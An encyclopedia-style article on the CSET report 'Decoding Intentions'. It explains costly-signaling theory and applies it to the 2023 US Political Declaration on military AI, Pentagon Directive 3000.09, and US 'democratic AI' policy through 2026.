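# Government signals in the report "Decoding Intentions": military AI declarations and state policy

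## The report and its theory of costly signals

*Decoding Intentions* is a policy report about how governments and companies can make their intentions for artificial intelligence (AI) believable. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. The report examines costly signals, which are statements or actions that convey intent because the sender loses something either by making them or by going back on them.

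The CSET report *Decoding Intentions* addresses the danger that rivals may misread each other's AI programs and escalate a dispute by mistake. It predicts that this risk will grow as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems. It also identifies a difficulty in reading intentions, since private companies lead much of the innovation and their motives may differ from those of their home governments. A foreign ministry trying to understand American intentions has to work out whether a laboratory's new product reflects US policy or only a business plan. Technical failure is a related hazard. According to CSET's summary of *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, the likelihood and consequences of failures in military AI systems are poorly understood, and a failure during a crisis could lead both sides to miscalculate.

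The report has three case studies. One covers signaling by major powers about military AI and autonomous weapons. Another covers US government signaling about "democratic AI", the report's term for AI developed and used with commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. The third covers how private companies release large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

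### Why a bare promise tells a rival little

War destroys value, so for almost any dispute there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states still fail to find it. Suppose two states must divide $100, and a war would give the winner all of it but cost each side $20. If each state thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. War can also follow when the two agree about the balance of forces but one misjudges how much the other cares about the issue, and so demands more than the other will give up without a fight.

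Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that states have incentives to misrepresent, because a government may win concessions by exaggerating its willingness to fight and may make itself vulnerable by revealing its true capabilities.

In Fearon's formal version of this argument, state B can announce anything it likes about its vital interests, state A then decides how much of a disputed good to seize, and B decides whether to fight. If the announcement doesn't affect either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases in which A chooses at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. This is because, if tough words persuaded A to take less, every B, resolved or not, would use the toughest words available, and A would have no reason to heed them.

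Economists call such statements cheap talk because there is no penalty for making or breaking them. Cheap talk can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the firm does not. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job, and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she gains nothing by lying, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. If she wants the hard job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her claim. In a middle case, Sally would like to seem abler than she is by some fixed amount *b*. The firm cannot then trust a precise claim, but it can still learn from a vague one, which has to be vaguer the larger *b* is. When only vague claims are available, any lie would exaggerate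 her ability by more than she wants.

Rival governments sometimes want the same outcome. Neither side gains from a war that starts with a false alarm, so each has some reason to tell the truth about an accident. "Decoding Intentions" cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a benefit to the United States after the Cuban Missile Crisis. This shared interest plausibly explains why the hotline was useful even though messages sent over it were not costly signals.

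Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that cheap talk can also be informative between adversaries. A state that feels threatened can build arms, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. When his model includes these further options, costless diplomatic statements can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. One interpretation is that hostile words risk provoking a damaging reaction, so a government does not use them lightly. This reasoning helps much less with friendly words, because a government with hostile plans loses nothing by promising to use military AI responsibly.

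### Four ways to make a signal costly

When words alone will not convince others, a government can back them with something it stands to lose. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea to the ancient Greek city-states, which exchanged oaths and, when oaths did not suffice, hostages. Its modern form owes most to Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to the Cold War. Schelling studied how to make a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others have reason to expect the sender to honor. His method was to make breaking the commitment impossible or very damaging to the sender.

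*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal, "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A state sinks costs by spending resources up front, for instance by mobilizing troops. A leader ties hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking. Fearon calls this political penalty an "audience cost", and later writers extend the term to the reputational penalty that allies and rivals impose.

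*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) observes that Fearon's two types of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands, differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender's later actions. Sunk costs fall when the signal is sent, whatever the sender does afterwards. The costs of tied hands fall later, and only if the sender reneges. Combining these two properties gives four types, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions* adopts all four and gives AI examples of each. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces the four types to Quek.

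| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | AI examples in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender that breaks its word pays | Unilateral AI policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Licensing and registration rules for AI algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
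| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting tools for AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: the sender can offset what it has paid | Investments in more interpretable AI models |

Quek's own examples come from military history. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO base at roughly $260 million a year. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. They are expensive to build, but a state that goes to war recovers part of the expense in lives saved and damage avoided, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. The report's interpretable models presumably work in a similar way. A system whose reasoning engineers can inspect costs more to develop, but an organization that intends to use it carefully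 recovers some of that cost.

Most real signals mix several mechanisms. A licensing regime for algorithms, which the report lists under sunk costs, costs money to set up and more each year to run. Installments have a weakness, since a sender may stop paying them. Quek observes that such a signal may need some form of tied hands to support it.

Quek then tested whether people find such signals believable. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary Country X that threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each person saw one mechanism at one level of cost, from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were as follows.

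| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Sunk costs and tied hands raised credibility only when the cost was high. Installment costs had the weakest effect, with no statistically significant difference even between a free signal and a very costly one. Only reducible costs helped at both low and high levels. Quek's respondents were ordinary Americans judging threats, so the results apply only loosely to officials judging a promise about AI. Still, the finding that a slightly costly signal persuades no better than a free one is a problem for diplomacy that relies on declarations, since their cost is often small.

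*Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. This definition does not fit this scheme very well. It describes tying hands and partly describes reducible costs, since a sender that defaults loses the chance to recover what it paid. It does not describe sunk costs, because a government that has built a testing range has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. That spending is still informative, because a government with no interest in testing would probably not have built the range. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signaling, which earlier scholars had often confused. Sunk spending is evidence of what a government currently wants, but does not by itself give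 that government a reason to behave well later.

Scholars dispute how strongly audience costs constrain leaders. Reiter argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands, because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 respondents in the United States, found that people in a threatened country do perceive the audience costs a foreign leader faces, and perceive them equally in democracies and dictatorships.

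### Reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

Much of this theory grew out of research on threats. A promise to use military AI responsibly, such as the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, is a reassurance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives reasons to think that reassurances are harder to make credible than threats. A state that threatens is tempted to overstate its opposition to its rival, while a state that reassures is tempted to seem more harmless than it is.

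Shifts in power make this worse. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because early aggression would invite containment. Its good behavior therefore reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. American observers had this problem with China in the early 2000s, when Chinese cooperation with US-led institutions was consistent with both friendly aims and biding time. The effect is reversed for threats, because a rising state that is ready to fight now will be even more ready when it has more power.

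A sincere state also takes a greater risk when it reassures than when it threatens. A leader who means to carry out a threat can stake any amount of reputation on it without losing any, since the penalty applies only to leaders who back down. The usual ways to reassure, such as cutting forces, forgoing efficient offensive weapons or signing an arms agreement that favors the other side, leave even a peaceful state more exposed to attack. Peaceful states therefore hold back, and a hostile state can easily copy the weak signals they do send. A military that opened its AI systems to foreign inspectors would similarly worry about what else the inspectors might learn.

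Yoder adds that a state trying to reassure a rival has reason to obscure its motives, so it will attribute any unfriendly act to an issue the rival cares little about. A state bargaining over a known dispute, by contrast, wants its rival to know which issues it values most. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its stand on Berlin more credible.

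Audience costs do less to make assurances credible than they do for threats. A hawkish public has little desire to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Allies might do so, but only if they object to the breach and can credibly threaten to leave. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were smaller for assurances than for threats, or absent. However, Takei concluded from a 2025 survey experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, that audience costs can make assurances credible. Yoder also allows that reassurance is possible, but under narrower conditions.

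### The chance of detection

Even a severe audience cost depends on the audience finding out. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the CSET report. Suppose that winning its rival's belief is worth 3 to a state, and that the state enjoys this benefit before anyone can discover a breach. Breaking the promise gains it a further 2. Discovery costs it 4, and the chance of discovery is *p*. Its options are then:

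- keep the promise, which yields 3;
- break the promise, which yields 3 + 2 − 4*p* = 5 − 4*p*;
- make no promise, which yields 2.

If discovery is certain (*p* = 1), breaking the promise yields 1, less than the 3 from keeping it, so the state keeps its word. If the chance of discovery is one in four (*p* = 0.25), breaking the promise yields 4 and the state cheats. The two options are equal at *p* = 0.5, where 5 − 4*p* = 3. The penalty deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the gain from cheating. Doubling the penalty to 8 would lower the threshold to 0.25, but if others never detect breaches (*p* = 0), no penalty has any effect.

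In this example, promising beats silence at every value of *p*, because the state can always keep its word and collect 3 instead of 2. A rival therefore learns nothing from the promise alone. If the rival also knows that *p* is only 0.25, it can foresee the breach and disbelieve the promise. The benefit of 3 then disappears, even for a state that would have kept its word out of principle. The verification methods that "Decoding Intentions" lists under installment costs therefore have a second use, because they raise *p* as well as costing money to maintain.

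## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

"Decoding Intentions" classifies unilateral AI policy statements as "tying hands", so a government that issues a declaration on military AI should face consequences only if it breaks its word and somebody holds this against it. The Political Declaration is a good test of whether that happens in practice. The report came out in October 2023, before the Declaration was revised and before any government other than the United States had publicly endorsed it.

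The U.S. State Department issued the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on February 16, 2023, in The Hague, at the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It listed twelve non-binding practices for militaries. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this draft as essentially a restatement of principles from other US policy documents. According to the commentary, the draft's main failing was that the United States was largely speaking alone.

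According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in an international law journal, 57 government representatives backed a joint "call to action" in The Hague. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited. China supported the call but not the Declaration. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, notes that the call mainly urged states to acknowledge AI's military significance and the importance of safety standards, and contained no substantial new measures. Supporting it committed China to less than endorsing the Declaration would have.

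### What the text asks, and what changed

The Declaration covers much more than weapons. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" also include decision aids for commanders, intelligence analysis, payroll, and software for recruiting and promoting personnel. Only Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration. Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army.

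The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan has published the full text of the revised version of November 2023, which has ten measures, lettered A to J. States should:

- have their militaries adopt the principles (A);
- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful (B);
- put senior officials in charge of overseeing high-consequence systems (C);
- reduce unintended bias (D);
- ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care" (E);
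- keep the development of AI systems auditable (F);
- train the people who use or approve them (G);
- give each system an explicit, well-defined use (H);
- test systems throughout their lives (I);
- build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves (J).

These measures describe what states "should" do, while a separate list covers what endorsing states "will" do, including implementing the measures, making their commitment public, releasing "appropriate information" about implementation and continuing to meet.

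Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced all twelve February practices. The number later fell to ten because the drafters dropped a practice on nuclear weapons and moved another, on continued discussions, into the list of commitments. They also reworded most of the rest.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No provision |
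| Military AI principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Records of how a system was developed | Auditable | Transparent to and auditable by the state's relevant defense personnel |
| Deactivation | Build systems so that operators can disengage or deactivate them | Use appropriate safeguards, with deactivation as one example |
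| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | No provision |
| Automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) | No provision | Train personnel to reduce the risk |
| Protection of civilians | No provision beyond compliance with the law | Consider how AI could improve it |

The nuclear clause was the most concrete restriction in the February text, but its removal did not mean that Washington had abandoned the policy. Kahn points out that the US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, already included human control of nuclear decisions, and suggests that a separate pledge by nuclear powers could be an "easy win". In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official, said that the United States had publicly committed, with Britain and France, that only a human being would decide to use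 nuclear weapons, and he invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. This commitment is narrower than the February clause, which also covered actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. On a natural reading, those actions would include the work of some of the software that would advise a president during an attack.

The revision therefore weakened the Declaration in several places where a firm promise would have mattered most, although the additions on automation bias and civilians are improvements. The weaker text received endorsements that the first version had not. It's unclear how much the wording contributed, because the State Department had also had nearly nine months to recruit supporters.

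### Who endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in London on November 1, 2023. Steene and Jenks count 32 states and Kahn counts 31, probably because only one figure includes the United States. Later that month, a U.S. State Department statement listed the United States and 45 others, while Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47. A Pentagon official put the total at 51 in January, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). One more state joined during a meeting of endorsers in March 2024, bringing the total to 54.

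More than half of the endorsers were European, but Kahn notes that they came from all five UN regional groups. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey endorsed the Declaration, as did Malawi and San Marino. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India among the countries that had not endorsed it. Israel was not on the State Department's November 2023 list either. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, cited analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

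These absences matter for signaling. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* presents costly signals as a way to communicate where trust is low, and China and Russia have little trust in the United States. A promise can still inform a rival that makes no promise in return. But a rival that does not join misses the meetings where endorsers explain how they carry out the measures, so it has less evidence for judging their conduct.

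The first such meeting took place on March 19 and 20, 2024. According to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), 161 representatives from 60 countries attended in person or online. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of the countries were endorsers and 14 were observers. They set up three working groups, which between them took on nine of the ten measures:

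| Working group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight, unintended bias |

Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told the site it was important for the Declaration to be "not just a piece of paper". South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the states that briefed the others on their policies, and Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for assessing AI projects. The organizers planned to hold the meeting every year. The discussions were closed to the public, which probably helped governments speak frankly but gave outsiders little information.

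### Directive 3000.09

Some of the Declaration generalizes rules that the Pentagon had already set for itself. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued it in November 2012 and updated it on January 25, 2023, three weeks before the Declaration's launch in The Hague. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, has criticized the directive in detail but acknowledges that the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

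The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The 2023 version also requires a review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or environment make it substantially different from the one officials approved. Steene and Jenks cite these senior reviews as an example of the oversight that measure C calls for.

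Specified high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch regards as a significant loophole. Secrecy around the reviews also makes it hard to tell how much the process constrains anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The absence of known reviews doesn't prove that the Pentagon ignored its own rule, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained it by noting that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. But if officials will not say whether a review has happened, a foreign government is unlikely to learn of a waiver.

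Human Rights Watch also objects to the wording. The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or specify who decides. The 2023 version removes several references to "control", a word that US diplomats had repeatedly opposed in talks on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official said the term had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that the requirement for human judgment remained. Another revision narrows the definition of an "unintended engagement" from force that damages unintended targets to force used against them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording no longer covers a strike that hits its intended target but also damages civilian infrastructure nearby. The official said the purpose was to broaden the definition.

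The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. A later administration can also rewrite the directive. Patell and Guest use "type shift" for a change in a state's aims that makes its earlier signals a poor guide, which can happen when new people take office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should pass a law setting a minimum level of human involvement in lethal force. Such a law would be harder to reverse than a directive.

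### Who would notice a broken promise?

The Declaration has some features of a costly signal. Endorsers put their names on a public list, so a state that openly repudiated the Declaration would embarrass itself in front of more than 50 others. The American promise has more substance than a speech because it also rests on a published directive that Pentagon officials have to follow. The meetings are a small installment cost, since they take up officials' time for as long as they continue. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that organizing the first one was useful in itself, because each government had to work out which of its agencies should be represented.

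Each of these costs is limited. The Declaration has no inspections or penalties, and Steene and Jenks stress that it adds nothing to endorsers' obligations under international law. Attending a conference takes little effort, and in Quek's experiment slightly costly signals were mostly no more persuasive than costless ones. The existing directive makes the American promise easier to believe, because the government had adopted many of these practices before anyone asked it to. But for the same reason, the promise requires little change from Washington and reveals little that a careful reader of Pentagon policy did not already know. An endorser with no military AI policy has more work to do, so the Declaration may be a costlier signal from Malawi than from the United States.

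The threat of an audience cost also depends on the chance of detection, as the previous section's example showed. The ratings below are inferred from the wording of the November text and do not come from CSET.

| Provision | Could an outsider see a breach? |
|---|---|
| Commit publicly and keep meeting | Yes. The list of endorsers is public, and a lapse in the meetings would be obvious |
| Release "appropriate information" on implementation | Partly. Silence is visible, but each state decides what is appropriate |
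| Adopt the principles (A) | Partly. An outsider can look for a published policy, but the text no longer requires one |
| Well-defined uses (H) | Sometimes, if the state has published a system's purpose and then visibly uses it for something else |
| Safeguards (J) | Sometimes. Others may see a system run out of control, but not whether its safeguards were "appropriate" |
| Legal steps and senior oversight (B, C) | Rarely, unless the state discloses its reviews |
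| Care, training and testing (E, G, I) | Rarely. An accident might prompt suspicion but would not prove a breach |
| Unintended bias and auditable records (D, F) | Hardly ever. The evidence is inside the defense ministry |

The promises that are easiest to check are the ones that take the least effort to keep. Most of the others concern how a military prepares and manages its systems, while outsiders mainly see results. Suppose an endorser's AI-guided drone destroys an ambulance. The drone may have been poorly tested or its operator badly trained, or the military may have followed every measure and the enemy jammed the drone's sensors. A rival that saw the strike could not tell which had happened, and the endorser could say that it had taken appropriate care.

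The drafters did not intend to provide that kind of evidence. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defense establishment audit its systems. They defend some of the loose wording on practical grounds. The text asks states to "minimize" unintended bias because no one can eliminate it, and "appropriate" testing allows for stricter tests where a failure would do more harm. These choices are reasonable for a guide to good practice, but they make it hard to show that a state has broken its promise.

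Critics see a different message in the Declaration. The United States opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which a clear majority of states in the UN talks favor. A representative of Stop Killer Robots called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work toward a treaty. A State Department official denied that the US-led process was meant to bypass the UN negotiations and said disagreements there should not prevent progress elsewhere. If the critics are right, the Declaration is mainly a signal to other governments that Washington wants to keep its options open.

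Human Rights Watch proposes banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, banning autonomous weapons that target people, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Such bans would set clearer limits than "appropriate care", but violations would still be hard to detect because someone watching a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

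### Norms without penalties

Kahn, an analyst at CSET, argues that the Declaration is useful whether or not it is a costly signal. She calls it a confidence-building measure, an arrangement to share information and make behavior more transparent so that rivals do not misread each other. Her Cold War examples include the Washington-Moscow hotline, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the advance notice of major troop movements under the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. Each dealt with a narrow part of the problem, and she thinks they worked because they reinforced one another. She expects the Declaration to help in the same way, as one of many initiatives that gradually establish what counts as responsible behavior.

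The 2024 CNAS commentary similarly describes the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, while acknowledging that it is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) had already called the February text a good step and urged Washington to make it multilateral by working with its closest allies. The endorsements that followed partly addressed that concern.

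This argument is strongest for measures that serve a military's own interests. Commanders don't want weapons that malfunction, so a government has some reason to mean what it says about testing and training even if no one can punish it for lying. Sharing methods can then make accidents less likely, including those a rival might mistake for an attack. Dean gave the example of a country that buys an AI application and then uses it for something it was not designed to do. Many governments may not know how to avoid such mistakes, and advice could help them more than the threat of a penalty.

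The argument is weaker where restraint would mean giving up a military advantage. A state that can win a battle by letting its weapons choose targets faster than people can check them has a motive to promise human judgment and then not exercise it. Kahn's Cold War comparison is also less apt, because a government that receives notice of a troop exercise can watch the exercise and check it against the notice, whereas the Declaration gives outsiders little they can use to check a state's assurances.

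Kahn recognizes part of this problem. She says endorsers need a way to measure progress on the principles, and she recommends separate agreements for uses of AI that the Declaration does not explicitly cover. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's toolkit, said after the March meeting that the task was to turn high-level principles into benchmarks, tests and metrics that let a military demonstrate its compliance. If endorsers published such results, their promises would be easier to check, and breaking them would have greater consequences.

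## Democratic AI and the report's advice to policymakers

While the Political Declaration is about how armed forces handle AI, the report's other government case study, on "democratic AI", is about the values a government promotes in AI generally, such as human rights and privacy.

US policies from 2022 and 2023 that fit this description varied in how much they cost. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, set out principles such as protection from algorithmic discrimination but was not binding. Other efforts had running costs. The White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023) announced that USAID, the US development agency, would add six programs promoting open and secure digital societies to its pilots in Serbia and Zambia. The United States had also just become chair of the Freedom Online Coalition for the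 first time in its 12 years.

In March 2023, President Biden also restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. CNAS (2023) described the order as a call to action for other democracies, and Canada, Costa Rica, France and Britain were among those that joined a statement on spyware. Spyware need not involve AI, but the order is closer to a costly signal than the Blueprint is, because it denied American agencies tools that some of them might have wanted.

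### Costs that nobody intended

CSET warns that signals can be "inadvertently costly" and gives democratic AI as its example. The message may alienate partners who do not share the values behind it, and it exposes the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

A breach with a partner makes the message more believable if a government that didn't mean it would have been unwilling to risk one. Suppose a security partner of the United States uses facial recognition to track dissidents. A government that cared only about its image would praise human rights in general terms and say nothing about the partner. A government that objects publicly, and loses access to a military base as a result, has shown that the principle matters to it, but only if its officials foresaw the loss. If the partner's anger surprised them, the breach mainly shows that they misjudged the partner. An unforeseen loss can still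 become informative later, if the government keeps its policy after learning the consequences.

A charge of hypocrisy depends more on what the government does next. When journalists uncover mass surveillance, a government that has preached privacy looks worse than one that never mentioned it. This is an audience cost, and the prospect of it should tie the government's hands a little. It has no such effect if the surveillance stays secret or the audience has already made up its mind. Critics who have considered the United States hypocritical since Edward Snowden revealed its surveillance programs in 2013 will make the accusation whatever Washington does, so their criticism gives it no extra reason to behave well.

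The same costly signal can persuade one audience and alarm another. A quarrel with an authoritarian partner might convince a democratic ally that Washington is sincere, but convince Beijing that Washington is assembling a bloc against it. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a response to a later US-led pact on supply chains, accused the United States and nine partners of using security as a pretext to build "an exclusive small circle". A club of democracies would invite the same complaint.

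### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

Biden's most ambitious statement on AI was his executive order of October 30, 2023, issued the same month as the CSET report. CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes the order's goal as protecting Americans' safety and privacy while keeping the country's competitive edge. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. It also directed the government's standards institute to write testing guidelines, and required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and follow new rules when their use of AI affected people's rights or safety.

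Owen Daniels, one of the report's three authors, discussed the order that December in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), a short notice of the article, reports that he emphasized the importance of clear signals in AI policymaking. The article's subtitle presents highlighting intent as a way for governments to avoid dangerous miscalculations about AI.

The order had some features of a costly signal. It gave agencies public deadlines, so outsiders could see whether they met them, and it committed officials to years of work. But an executive order binds only the president's subordinates, and the president can revoke it with a signature. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed senior officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models,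 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

Only parts of the democratic AI program survived under the Trump administration. New White House guidance in April 2025 kept the chief AI officers, but the administration closed USAID that July. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The new memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of US citizens. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, so it reveals less about the government's intentions than a new restriction would.

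The revocation shows that an audience cost attaches to the leader who made the promise and may not pass to a successor, not that Biden was insincere. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, so Trump's supporters would have had more reason to complain if he had kept it. This change in the sender's aims is the "type shift" that Patell and Guest describe, and they point out that standard models of costly signaling exclude it by holding those aims fixed.

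Foreign governments therefore have to consider American elections as well as the current president's sincerity. If each presidential election had an even chance of producing someone who would revoke an order, the order would have a one-in-four chance of surviving two elections, even if the president who signed it was sincere. Repealing a statute, by contrast, normally takes both houses of Congress as well as the president. For commitments not backed by a statute, Patell and Guest suggest that continuous diplomacy can help, since each new round of talks gives evidence of what the people now in charge want.

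### Washington rejects global AI governance

By June 2026 the United States was sending a very different message. Officials spoke on June 25 at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau urging countries to "dispel the myth" of AI global governance developing in bodies such as the United Nations or China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Jacob Helberg, another senior official, said governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity. He also promoted "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement along these lines.

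This message appealed to free markets more than to human rights, which reduced the risk of the breach that CSET had warned about. Tanner and colleagues list Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state, among the ten partners that joined Pax Silica at the summit, alongside Germany and the Netherlands. A coalition that does not require its members to respect civil liberties can admit more countries, but outsiders can then infer little from membership about how a government will use AI on its own people.

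Despite this rejection, a White House adviser spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva two weeks later, emphasizing adoption, growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". The US position still stood out. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) similarly reported that China did not oppose international oversight within the UN. However, China's openness is weak evidence of its intentions, because Beijing risks little by endorsing oversight while American opposition makes a demanding agreement unlikely.

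### Strategy, channels and company messages

CSET advises policymakers to use costly signals as one tool within a comprehensive strategy, because an isolated gesture is easy to misread. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which pressed agencies to adopt advanced AI and apply it responsibly, is an example of a signal that was part of a wider strategy. Vivek Chilukuri, writing for CNAS (2024), thought this combination gave the United States a chance to show other countries how to lead in AI while respecting civil liberties and the law of armed conflict. CSET's recommendation is hard to act on, though. Few officials would oppose a coherent strategy, but they still have to decide which goal should give way when, for instance, a useful partner abuses human rights.

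Governments usually ask whether to "conceal or reveal" a capability, and CSET's "Decoding Intentions" urges them to consider also how to reveal it and through which channel. For some of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs, for example, the defense secretary can limit reporting to a handful of senior members and staff on congressional committees. Patell and Guest propose ending that exemption for weapons derived from AI, so that more of Congress would know about them without the public learning how they work. A private assurance to a rival would reveal even less, but they class such assurances as cheap talk. A public change to Directive 3000.09 would carry more weight, but rivals might conclude that the Pentagon had discovered something new and speed up their own programs.

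The report also recommends pairing government messages with company messages. A rival that hears a promise from Washington will also check whether the laboratories act consistently with it. In July 2023, as Lawfare recounts, the Biden administration brought the leaders of seven AI companies to the White House, where they voluntarily committed to safety practices. The executive order followed three months later, so government and industry were publicly aligned.

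In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its software for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the government had never before applied that label to an American company. A foreign observer could reasonably have wondered whether to believe the government or the company about American plans for military AI.

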